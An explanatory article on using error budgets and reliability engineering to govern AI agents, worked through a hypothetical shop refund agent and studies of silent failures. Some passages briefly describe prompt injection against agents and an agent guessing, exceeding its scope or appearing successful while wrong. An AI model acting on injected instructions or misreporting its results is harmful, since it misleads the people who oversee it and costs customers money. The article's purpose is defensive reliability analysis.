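Telukunta and colleagues believe they are the first to state the link between budget and autonomy as a governance mechanism, but Microsoft had published something close to it four months earlier. In early April, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit and named site reliability engineering among the fields it had borrowed from. A week later, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, described a rule for policy violations. When more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the system restricts the agent's capabilities until it recovers. The rule has one threshold instead of a sliding scale, but it still reduces autonomy once a budget is spent.

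The rule is part of the Agent SRE package, which Microsoft's *Agent SRE* page describes as a signed public preview that may still change. An individual engineer maintains a separate library, agentsre, and presents it in *Architecting Runtime Reliability & Semantic Observability for Agentic AI Systems*.

Microsoft's package has seven built-in indicators. The targets here are Microsoft's own examples.

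| Indicator | Example target | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 99.5% of tasks correct | Faulty reasoning that raises no error |
| Tool-call accuracy | 99.9% correct choice of tool | Wrong tool or wrong inputs |
| Response time | 95% of single steps under 5 seconds | Reasoning loops |
| Cost per task | Average under $0.50 | Runaway tool use |
| Policy compliance | 100% | Safety violations |
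| Delegation depth | At most 3 hops | Agents passing work on without limit |
| Hallucination rate | Under 1% factual errors | Confident wrong answers |

The examples aren't all consistent. A target of 100% for policy compliance leaves no error budget, while the rule in the blog post allows violations in up to 1% of actions. The target for hallucinations is under 1% in Microsoft's list and 5% in a code sample on the same page. A team that installs the package should set its own numbers.

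Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance*, the specification for the package, lists four responses to an empty budget. The system can send an alert, freeze deployments, open a circuit breaker or throttle the agent. A circuit breaker is a switch that cuts off a failing component and later lets a little work through to see whether it has recovered. Throttling means giving the agent fewer requests.

Throttling reduces the number of mistakes but not the error rate. If the refund agent gets 2% of its runs wrong, halving its traffic to 500 runs cuts its mistakes from 20 to 10, but also cuts its budget from 10 mistakes to 5. The agent is still failing at twice the rate its target allows. Throttling makes more sense against runaway loops, where the volume of activity is the problem.

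Microsoft advertises the package as a way to catch an agent that approves a fraudulent transaction while every technical monitor shows green. The package can't guarantee this, because in the sample code the customer's own program reports whether each task succeeded. If that program reports success whenever the payment system returns no error, the budget will stay full however many refunds go to the wrong people. The package includes language-model graders, which could give better verdicts if they are accurate. Microsoft also cites 1,257 automated tests, but these check the package's code and don't measure whether the agents it governs make fewer mistakes.

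The sample release plan is suited to far more traffic than the refund agent gets. A new version first handles all requests in a preview mode for an hour. It then takes 5% of real traffic for two hours and 25% for four hours before it goes to everyone. At the refund agent's 1.4 runs an hour, the new version would handle about three runs before taking over all refunds.

### Separate budgets and written agreements

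Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, published in September 2026, recommends measuring a few important behaviours separately, each with its own budget if needed, instead of using a single total. Grafana Labs sells monitoring software, and the article promotes its product for evaluating agents. The behaviours could include whether answers are grounded in the material the agent was given, whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether it was toxic, slow or expensive. A grader, often another language model, reads a conversation and scores it. For some checks, such as whether a reply contains a secret key, a simple text search is enough. If the grader uses a scale from one to five, the team can count four and above as a pass, so that every behaviour is measured as a percentage with a target.

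Separate budgets keep good scores for speed and cost from masking an agent's wrong answers. They also produce more false alarms. With one budget of ten failures a month, an agent that averages exactly ten overspends in about 42% of months. With five such budgets, and failure counts that varied independently, it would overspend at least one in about 93% of months. A team that froze releases after every overspend would hardly ever release anything. It could freeze releases for only one or two of the budgets and treat the others as information.

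All of these designs can count a failure against the budget only if somebody notices it. In a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), only 58% said they could reliably catch hallucinations. The figure is self-reported, and Splunk sells tools for this.

When grading is slow, a team can keep two error budgets. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a fast budget based on a rough signal, such as how often users retry, and a slow one based on graded samples. The fast budget triggers alerts in real time, while the slow one is updated weekly and used for management decisions. For the refund agent, the rough signal might be the share of customers who write again within three days. If that share stayed flat while the graded error rate rose, the shop would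 know that the signal no longer tracked errors.

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) addresses an earlier step, writing down what the two sides expect. Jouneaux and Cabot argue that no existing language for service agreements suits agents, partly because nobody agrees on what quality means for them. They extend ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics, with sections for sustainability and for properties of the output, such as conciseness and consistency. They also add autonomy, meaning how much the agent has to involve the user, and broaden existing entries such as functional correctness, which now covers the accuracy of a model's results.

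An agreement in this language is a structured text file that a program can read. Each of its guarantee terms names the agent it applies to, any conditions that must hold first, and one or more objectives. In one example, the average delay before the agent starts to reply must be under one second over the last ten messages. Each metric has an uncertainty value, because the same model can give different results on the same input. A drift metric compares one period with the previous one to show whether the agent is changing.

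The AgentSLA language has no error budget, and a guarantee term has no field for what happens when the agent misses an objective. Google distinguishes agreements from objectives by whether a miss has a stated consequence, so by that test an AgentSLA file is closer to a set of objectives than to an agreement. The file would still be a useful place to record a budget's terms. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists what else a contract for agents should specify, including how to measure the share of the agent's work that somebody has validated and how to cap the cost of an agent that can retry and delegate. The validated share matters a great deal for a budget, because ten wrong runs found among 1,000 indicate a much higher failure rate if the team checked only 100 runs than if it checked them all.

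### Freezing changes or reducing autonomy

When an agent's error budget runs out, the company can stop changing the agent, as Google does with its services, or reduce what the agent may do without review, as Telukunta and colleagues propose. These responses address different causes of failure.

A release freeze makes sense at Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, according to Treynor Sloss. Suppose the refund agent normally gets eight runs a month wrong, and a new prompt raises this to 20. The shop can withdraw the prompt and hold further releases, which will bring the agent back to eight wrong runs a month, within its budget.

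Now suppose the agent gets 20 runs a month wrong even though nobody has changed it. It misreads some messages and misapplies some rules, and it will do the same next month. A freeze removes none of these errors and may even preserve them, because the agent needs a better prompt or model to get back within its target, and a strict freeze blocks both. Thurgood's policy for web services avoids this deadlock by exempting urgent fixes. An agent's policy needs a similar exemption, but fixes to an agent are harder to separate from other changes. An engineer who adds a sentence about foreign currencies to the prompt may also alter how the agent handles ordinary orders, so even a fix needs testing on the full range of requests.

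Telukunta and colleagues give no figure for agents comparable to Google's 70%, but their collection of 62 incidents suggests that many failures have other causes. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, is among the most common mechanisms in the 52 failures they trace first to a single agent. A freeze wouldn't stop an attacker. However, Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that public records contain more spectacular failures than quiet ones, so attacks probably make up a larger share of their collection than of everyday errors.

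Reducing autonomy works whatever the cause, provided the reviewers catch the mistakes. If the refund agent gets 20 runs wrong, the shop could have a person approve every refund above $50. If this covers six of the 20 mistakes and the reviewer catches five, 15 wrong runs still reach customers. That is over the budget, but the shop has stopped most of the expensive mistakes. If a person reviews all 1,000 runs with the same accuracy, only about three mistakes get through. At five minutes each, those reviews take 83 hours a month, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

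*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) includes this cost in its account of autonomy as a "budgeted privilege". It treats money, reliability and human attention as three limited resources, and recommends choosing the plan p that maximises

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

Here E[V] is the expected value of the work, C is the computing cost, E[L] is the expected loss from failures and H is the human attention the plan is expected to need. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν, and any plan must also meet its security rules and service objectives. Unlike a count of failures, the loss term distinguishes a $5 mistake from a $5,000 one. If reviewers are scarce, ν is high, and it may be better to respond to failures by no longer using the agent for some tasks than by adding more review.

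When a rule reduces an agent's autonomy, the shop should still count every wrong refund the agent proposes against the error budget, including those a reviewer stops. Under full review, the number of wrong refunds that reach customers falls from 20 to three. If the shop counts only those three, the budget recovers and the agent regains its autonomy, but it makes 20 mistakes the next month because it hasn't improved. Review also gives the shop a verdict on runs it might otherwise never have checked.

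### Changes the deployer did not make

A company that rents its model from a provider controls only part of its agent. The provider may update the model or its safety filters, or retire a version the company depends on. The owner of a connected tool can also change how the tool works. A release freeze at the company prevents none of these changes, so the agent's behaviour can shift even in a month when the company releases nothing. Thurgood's policy partly excuses a team when the fault lies with another team that has already frozen its releases, but an outside provider has no duty to freeze its releases because one customer has overspent its error budget.

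If a provider offers fixed versions of a model, the shop can use one and treat the move to the next as an ordinary release, which it can test and postpone until the provider retires the old version. Microsoft's package records a fingerprint of each tool's definition and reports when it changes. This detects a renamed field, but not a change in the data a tool returns if its definition stays the same.

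The remaining changes can be detected only from the agent's results. AgentSLA's drift metric would compare this week's share of correct runs with last week's. But the refund agent has only about 233 runs a week, and at that volume chance alone typically moves the difference by about 0.9 percentage points, so a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would be hard to detect. A fixed set of test cases works better, because the shop can run hundreds of them every night and the cases never change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google evaluates its own operations agents nightly. If the grader is also a language model, it needs the same precaution, because an upgrade to the grading model can look like a change in the agent's quality, according to tianpan.co.

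When the tests show that the provider has changed something, the shop often has no earlier version to go back to. Reducing the agent's autonomy may then be the only response the shop can make the same day.

### A sample policy for the refund agent

The following illustrative policy isn't taken from any company, and nobody has tested its thresholds. It combines both responses and assumes that the shop learns within a few days whether each run was right, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

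| Wrong runs in the last 30 days | What the agent may do alone | Changes to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Pay refunds up to $200 | Normal releases after testing |
| 6–8 | Pay refunds up to $50 | One change at a time, after testing |
| 9–10 | Pay refunds up to $20 | Fixes only |
| 11 or more | Nothing; a person approves every refund and refusal | Frozen, except for fixes and a return to an earlier version |

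1. A run is wrong if the agent proposed the wrong amount, the wrong recipient or the wrong refusal. It counts even if a reviewer stopped it.
2. The shop sorts wrong runs by cause each week. If three or more share a cause, someone must work on that cause before anything else.
3. Errors caused by the model provider or a connected tool count in full, since the customer suffers either way. If the shop can't reverse the change, it moves the agent down one band immediately.
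4. A refund of more than $1,000 to the wrong person stops all automatic payments, whatever budget remains.
5. The agent moves up one band at a time, after at least two weeks in which its count has met the better band's limit.
6. The head of customer service owns the target and settles disputes about what counts as wrong.

The fourth rule is a simpler substitute for giving each class of failure its own limit based on severity. The fifth rule keeps the agent from gaining and losing autonomy every few days as old mistakes drop out of the window.

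The bands are stricter than they look. An agent exactly on target would be in the top band only about 7% of the time and in the bottom band about 42% of the time. To be within the top band's limit more than half the time, it needs a failure rate of about 0.5%, half of what the target allows. The shop may want that, since it gives the agent the most freedom only when the agent is clearly better than required. If it doesn't, it should raise the thresholds or judge the agent over a longer period. A company that copied the common practice of acting at half the budget without doing this calculation would find its agent restricted nearly all year and might wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse.

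### The objection from unpredictability

Some engineers doubt that methods from site reliability engineering (SRE) can carry over to agents at all, because web services are predictable and agents aren't. Even material that promotes the idea shares this premise. *Agent Reliability Engineering*, Microsoft's tutorial for its Agent SRE package, says that traditional services "fail in predictable ways", such as timeouts and crashes, and that agents add new kinds of failure. Tyagi, in a developer's post also titled *Agent SRE*, describes web failures as deterministic and reproducible, so an engineer can read the log, find the fault and fix it. An agent may give worse answers for hours before anybody notices. Microsoft and Tyagi both conclude that agents need an adapted version of SRE, but a sceptic could conclude instead that a method designed for predictable systems has little to offer agents.

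Error budgets require operators to recognise failures when they occur and to have some idea of how often they occur, but not to predict particular failures. In a service with 3 million requests and a 99.9% objective, the budget allows 3,000 failures. Nobody knows in advance which requests will fail, or whether the cause will be a bad disk, a lost network connection or two processes that collide once in a million attempts. Telukunta and colleagues describe SRE as a discipline for large stochastic systems, meaning systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance. By this standard, the refund agent's random mistakes are the sort of failure an error budget was designed to handle.

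This answers the objection for the timing of failures, but it works less well for the types of failure. A web server has a short list of error codes, and an engineer can decide in advance which ones count. An agent that writes its own messages can do things nobody thought to list. The refund agent might pay the right refund but also promise the customer free delivery for life, and the sample policy would count that run as correct. Telukunta and colleagues include scope violations in their budget, which would cover such a promise, but somebody still has to read the message to identify the violation.

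The reply also depends on last month's failure rate helping to predict next month's. For a web service with steady traffic, it usually does. An agent's failure rate depends on what people ask it, and some of them may be trying to make it fail. If someone finds a message that persuades the refund agent to pay for goods never returned, they can send it from a hundred accounts in an afternoon. The shop's error budget may have been full that morning, in which case a rule that grants more autonomy for a full budget would have given the agent its highest payment limit.

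## Running services that were available and wrong

The shop can't tell from ordinary monitoring which of its refunds went wrong. Engineers dealt with this kind of failure in large services long before they had agents, and they have described how they found it and why finding it often took so long.

### What an availability figure counts

A web server sends a three-digit status code with each response. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 to 599 mean something failed on the server. In the workbook's example of a mobile game, Google counts responses in the 500s against the objective and treats every other response as successful.

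This is a sensible way to measure whether a service is up, since a server can detect a lost database connection, but it can't detect whether the content it sent was what the user needed. For a refund, that depends on what the customer bought, the shop's refund rules, and sometimes what the customer meant by a vague message. Similarly, if the provider of the agent's underlying model publishes an uptime figure, the shop learns how often the model responded but still has to find out how often it responded well.

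Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the first book, counts an HTTP 500 response as an explicit error and a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit one. Monitoring where requests enter the system catches explicit errors fairly well, but only an end-to-end test can detect wrong content.

Suppose a service responds to 99.9% of requests and 95% of its responses are right. The share of requests with a good outcome is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9%. Perfect availability would raise that only to 95%, while raising correctness from 95% to 96% would bring it to about 95.9%.

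| Availability | 95% of responses right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.05% | 98.01% | 98.90% |
| 99.9% | 94.91% | 98.90% | 99.80% |
| 99.99% | 94.99% | 98.99% | 99.89% |

Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about 0.09 points in every column. That removes less than 2% of the bad outcomes when 95% of responses are right, but 45% of them when 99.9% are right, as in the last column. Availability is therefore a poor target for an agent that gets one answer in twenty wrong, though it is a good one for a service whose answers are nearly always right.

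### How Google handles correctness

Google usually doesn't hold its SRE team responsible for correctness, because correctness often depends on the data in a system and not on the infrastructure. An SRE team can add machines or undo a release, but it has no special knowledge of whether a customer's record is accurate. Google's chapter on objectives doesn't say who should be responsible instead. That question is harder to leave open for an agent, because most of its failures are wrong answers, which it can give even when its infrastructure works perfectly. The sample policy makes the head of customer service responsible for correctness, who knows what a correct refund looks like.

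A percentage that sounds strict for uptime can be far too loose for content. Google's *Data Integrity* points out that 99.99% uptime allows about an hour of downtime a year, which most users would accept. But if 99.99% of the bytes in a 2-gigabyte program or database are good, up to 200 kilobytes are garbled, and in most cases the program won't run or the database won't open. Similarly, a refund issued by an AI agent can fail because one digit of the account number is wrong, even if every word of the agent's reply is right.

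The chapter also gives the example of a file that goes bad once a year. If its operators notice before any user does, withdraw it and restore it within half an hour, the file is still available more than 99.99% of the time, and no user sees the bad version. Quick detection turns a correctness failure into a short outage that fits within an ordinary error budget. Holding refund payments for a day also depends on quick detection.

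Google's experience suggests this is often too optimistic. In a study of 19 data recoveries at the company, the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke links between records. The hardest cases involved slow, low-level corruption that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug. Engineers then need older copies of the data, which they have to merge with everything users have done since.

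For data pipelines, Google does recommend correctness objectives. A pipeline is a program that takes in records, transforms them and stores the result somewhere else, such as a billing system that turns usage logs into invoices. The indicator is the share of incoming records that produce the right value. Google suggests two ways to measure it:

- Feed in data with known outputs and count how often the pipeline produces them.
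- Take a sample of real inputs and recalculate the outputs by a separate method, which may be too slow or expensive to use for everything.

Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* gives the example of an objective that no more than 0.1% of invoices are wrong in a quarter. It also suggests limiting how many hours or days a pipeline serves bad data. For the refund agent, that limit would cover how long the shop takes to find and stop a recurring mistake, which a monthly count of wrong runs doesn't measure.

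The measurement has to cover the whole pipeline. In one of Google's examples, an early stage adds a field to each record for a later stage to use, but the later stage isn't designed to handle the field and drops it. Both stages report no errors, and the user never sees the data. An agent's steps can also fail to fit together, for instance when it looks up the correct order but applies the rules for a different product.

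These methods only partly transfer to agents. An invoice has one correct total, which a second program can calculate. The shop can recalculate a refund amount in the same way, but someone has to judge whether a customer's description of a scratched table counts as damage.

When nobody can calculate the right answer, a team can watch for unusual results. An article from the computing association USENIX describes a correctness objective for a product recommendation system, based on the share of recommendations that users click. A sudden drop may mean the recommendations have become less relevant, while a sudden rise may mean the system has offered customers a deal that will ruin the business. The shop could monitor its refund agent's approval rate in the same way. If the agent normally approves 70% of requests and completes about 233 runs a week, chance typically moves the weekly rate by three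 points, so a jump to 85% would be a clear warning. But if the share of wrong runs rose from 1% to 3%, the approval rate would move by about two points at most, and the shop probably wouldn't notice.

### Processors that miscalculate

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of Google's processors kept running but gave wrong results. The faults were in individual cores, the parts of a processor that execute instructions, and the paper calls such cores "mercurial". Often the only symptom is a wrong calculation, whereas most software relies on the assumption that a broken processor will stop working.

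According to *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021), a reader's summary of the paper, Google encountered the problem after a harmless-looking code change made its servers use certain instructions more often. Results began to come out wrong, and a small number of machines were responsible. A passage quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* gives the frequency as a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

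The same newsletter quotes the paper's description of a core that encrypted data incorrectly and reversed its own mistake when it decrypted the data. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on the faulty core would therefore have passed every time. Using one copy of a language model to check another carries a similar risk, since both may misread a message in the same way.

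Facebook had a similar problem to Google's. Its paper *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case in which a faulty processor led to missing rows in a database, and warns that such problems can take months to track down.

Google has since measured the problem more thoroughly. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) define silent corruption as a program ending normally, with no sign of an error, but with the wrong output. A silent failure in an agent is almost exactly the same. They estimate that about 1,000 in every million processors cause silent corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and they treat these figures as lower bounds because their tests can't exercise everything a processor does. In tests of processors already known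 to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days.

A table in the paper lists how Google found its defective machines on one widely used platform, both those that crashed and those that silently gave wrong results. Each row includes only machines that the methods above it had missed.

| How Google found the machine | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
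|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests after deployment, on spare capacity or idle machines | 29% | 1,099 |
| Investigation of known signals and suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important services | 10% | 393 |

Google found 88% of these machines after deployment, even though it tests for several days beforehand. Finding the cause was even harder. Google sent fewer than 10% of the defective processors back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault.

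*Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (Bacon, 2022) reports that Spanner, Google's global database, detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week, while its service-level agreement promises 99.999% availability. That is extremely rare for a system handling over a billion queries per second, but Bacon says some further errors go undetected and he can't say how many.

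Engineers first noticed the problem through crashes. They investigate every Spanner server crash, and crashes caused by software bugs normally have something in common, such as the line of code where they occur. Over several years, the engineers saw more and more crashes with nothing in common except the machine. They learned to combine clues from months apart, so that a failed checksum (a number used to detect changes in data) and an operating-system crash nine months earlier could be enough to condemn a machine.

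Spanner also compares its copies of each database once a week by default. This comparison uses a lot of computing resources, and corruption can go undetected for up to a week. The comparison can also miss an error if new data overwrites the bad value first.

### How many errors pass before anyone acts

Bacon offers a simple model of how many corrupt results a faulty chip produces before Google removes it:

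n = K × (E ÷ D) × (Q ÷ H)

K is the number of detected faults that engineers need before they act. E is the share of faults that give users wrong data, and D is the share that produce a detectable error. Q is the share of the chip's time spent running Spanner, and H is the share spent running any program that can reveal a fault. (The paper prints the last ratio upside down, but its derivation and conclusions require this form.)

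The chip's failure rate doesn't appear in the formula. A chip that fails more often does damage faster, but engineers also catch it sooner, and the two effects cancel out. Bacon adds that this holds only if engineers find the fault before they retire the chip for age.

The model fits the refund agent well. Suppose the shop investigates after three complaints about the same fault, and customers report one wrong refund in ten. Every wrong refund does harm, so E is 1, D is 0.1, and the time ratio drops out. On average, the agent makes 3 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 30 wrong refunds before the shop investigates. The total is the same whether the agent makes ten a month for three months or 30 in one month.

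The shop can reduce the damage by acting after fewer complaints or by detecting a larger share of the mistakes. If it detected one in three, the total would fall to nine. Complaints are an especially poor way to detect overpayments, because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

### When the monitor and the user disagree

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe a related problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They say a gray failure occurs when at least one user observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy. A user can be a person or another program.

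In one type of Azure incident, a driver bug cut off the network inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. The software that detected failures relied on heartbeats, regular messages confirming that the machine was still running. Another program on the same physical computer relayed these messages without using the broken connection, so the software recorded the machine as healthy except when the user rebooted it. Azure didn't begin repairs until a user reported the fault.

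Automatic repair can also make a hidden fault worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug concealed this. The storage manager kept sending it data, so the server crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector marked the server as beyond repair and removed it. Its removal put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

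Spare equipment can also make a service less reliable. If a request sends messages to m servers, each through one of n switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵐ. With four switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%. If one switch stops completely, the network routes messages around it and users notice nothing. But the network keeps using a switch that still runs and randomly loses some messages, which can delay nearly every request. Each added switch is another place where such a fault can occur.

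Huang and colleagues say gray failures are behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure and don't give a count. They recommend combining reports from many parts of the system and measuring what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers.

Agents can fail in a way that Huang and colleagues' definition of gray failure doesn't cover. In a gray failure, someone using the system can tell that something is wrong. If neither the user nor the monitor observes a problem, Huang and colleagues don't count it as a failure. This is reasonable for a slow network, since a delay that nobody notices does little harm. But a manager who believes a wrong figure from an agent has also observed no problem, and may make a bad decision based on it.

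### A healthcare agent's plausible figure

In August 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks described an agent that came close to this. Insurance analysts used it to query data about healthcare providers and claims in plain English. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. The agent wrote a valid database query, the query ran, and the result looked reasonable.

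The reviewer found three mistakes in the figure. It included people on Original Medicare, which the government runs directly. It used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that omitted newly added codes for heart failure. It also started a year too early. Thoughtworks' own end-to-end evaluation had missed all three.

When the company traced the request, it found failures in two parts of the system with different owners. The definitions the agent relied on were out of date, and the description of the data didn't distinguish the two kinds of Medicare plan. Thoughtworks calls this a governance failure, not a hallucination. A better model might have avoided the date error, but it would have struggled to apply codes that were missing from its list.

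Google claims that end-to-end tests are the way to detect wrong content. Its pipeline tests compare the output with a known right answer, and a test of that kind could have caught the wrong figure. Thoughtworks' evaluation checked only that the query ran and that the output was plausible, so this case doesn't contradict Google's claim.

Thoughtworks recommends checking each layer separately. For each one, a team writes down what must be true, how much deviation it will tolerate, who is responsible, and what happens when the check fails. The tolerance for the diagnosis codes is zero, and a missing or outdated code blocks the affected data until the clinical team fixes it.

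This is a single case from a company that sells such work, and it includes no error rate. It still illustrates two difficulties for an error budget. First, the outdated list would affect every question about heart failure, so counting one wrong run would greatly understate the problem. Second, the reader caught the mistake because they knew the subject, so a budget based on users' reports would have depended on who happened to ask.

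### The incentive to answer wrongly

Blocking bad data replaces a plausible wrong answer with no answer. This is usually better for the user, but it makes a target for completed requests harder to meet. Spanner's engineers face a similar choice when they add checks that stop a server if something that should be impossible happens, such as sorted results coming out in the wrong order. The crash counts as a failure, whereas the wrong result would have counted as a success. Bacon considers these checks effective, but each one is a judgement call, because a software bug that trips the same check everywhere can make servers crash repeatedly. A team judged on availability alone would have a reason to leave such checks out, although Bacon doesn't report that any team did.

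Whenever the refund agent is unsure about a request, it faces the same choice between guessing and handing the request to a person. Suppose it is unsure about 40 of the month's 1,000 requests and would guess right on 60% of those 40. It makes five mistakes on the other 960.

| Result for 1,000 requests | Hands over 40 | Guesses on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished without a person | 960 (96%) | 1,000 (100%) |
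| Runs the agent got right | 955 | 979 |
| Runs the agent got wrong | 5 | 21 |

A target for completed runs favours guessing. So does a target for the share of all requests that the agent gets right, because a handover scores zero and a guess scores 0.6 on average. If the shop counted each handover as a failure, the cautious agent would have 45 failures against a budget of ten, and the guessing agent would have 21. Whether measuring correctness removes the incentive to guess therefore depends on how the shop counts handovers.

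The shop should count only wrong runs against the budget, as the sample policy does. The cautious agent then stays within its budget of ten, while the guessing agent exceeds it. The shop also needs a second objective, such as having the agent finish at least 95% of runs alone, because otherwise the agent could meet the first by handing over every run. Google's example game similarly has a separate quality indicator, which records degraded responses when the game displays generic pictures because it can't load players' own.

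The cost of each outcome determines how sure the agent should be before it acts. If a handover costs $5 in staff time and a wrong refund costs $60 on average, guessing is cheaper only when the chance of a mistake is below 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. On the 40 doubtful requests that chance is 40%, so the agent should hand them over. The threshold would be far lower for a $5,000 refund. The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, and an overconfident agent will act when it should hand the request over.

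### Failures that produce no postmortem

A failure that nobody notices doesn't reduce the recorded budget, so it never triggers the postmortem that a policy like Thurgood's requires. Suppose the refund agent gets 40 runs wrong in a month and customers complain about four. The shop's records show a success rate of 99.6% and room for six more failures in the budget, but the true rate is 96%. Under the sample policy, the agent would be in the top band and could pay refunds of up to $200 without approval.

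For the same reason, published postmortems can't show what share of failures goes undetected. They also make operators seem quicker to find faults than they are. If engineers found nine faults after a month each and a tenth fault is still undetected after two years, the average detection time in the nine postmortems is one month.

Engineers can complete an investigation and still identify the wrong cause. Bacon says Spanner's engineers have let software bugs reach users because they mistook very rare failures for hardware faults. Engineers who have spent days tracing an error to a faulty chip are also less inclined to investigate the next error.

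The shop can find out more only by checking runs that nobody complained about. If it checked a random 100 of the other 996 and judged them correctly, it would find three or four wrong ones on average, enough to suggest that the true total was several times its budget.

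## Controlled tests of how often agents fail and report success

The shop can use spot checks to estimate how many refunds went wrong, but somebody has to work out the right answer for each one checked. Researchers who build a test know the right answers in advance. They can count every failure, give an agent the same task several times, and compare what it did with what it told the customer.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

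In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles a simulated customer of an airline or online shop. A program checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state. They also defined pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, as distinct from pass@k, the chance that it succeeds on at least one.

If an agent attempts a task several times, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

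In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave three models from 2025 four attempts at each τ-bench task. The last column of the table shows what pass^4 would have been if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

| Model and tasks | Single attempt | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 92% | 58% | 39% |
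| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 84% | 46% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 83% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 74% | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 62% | 28% | 5% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 62% | 18% | 3% |

The models did much better on pass^4 than they would have if their failures were independent, because they tended to fail the same tasks each time. GPT-5 failed 26% of the airline tasks on all four attempts, and those tasks accounted for about two thirds of its airline failures. It failed only 8% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, and most of its shop failures came from tasks it sometimes got right.

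The test itself causes some of the repeated failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly is marked as failing every time. Still, Wan and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models on a different test.

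An average success rate doesn't show this pattern. Suppose one refund agent has a 1% chance of error on every request, while another always fails on refunds to gift cards, which make up 1% of requests, and gets everything else right. At 1,000 requests a month, both average ten wrong runs, but pass^4 is 96% for the first agent and 99% for the second.

The shop would need different remedies for these two agents. If the errors were scattered, it could have the agent work out each refund twice before paying. The two answers would disagree about 20 times a month, and a person could settle those cases. This check wouldn't catch the blind spot, because both answers would be wrong in the same way. But once the shop discovered the problem with gift cards, it could send those ten requests to a person and have almost no errors left. The size of the budget still depends on the ordinary success rate,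 because each customer normally asks for a refund once.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeatability is only one part of reliability. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into 12 measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed the audit.

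| Dimension | What the measures cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes still vary, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models handle tool failures and new formats well, but rewording still trips many of them |
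| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | The match has improved; the separation has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models break far fewer rules |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the score needs to be read alongside the success rate. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

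Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points and small differences between models may be due to chance.

Two of the results matter directly to the refund agent. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation for every model. The shop's plan to hand doubtful requests to a person works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. If an agent is 95% confident about every refund and gets 95% of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the shop can't use that confidence to tell which refunds to check.

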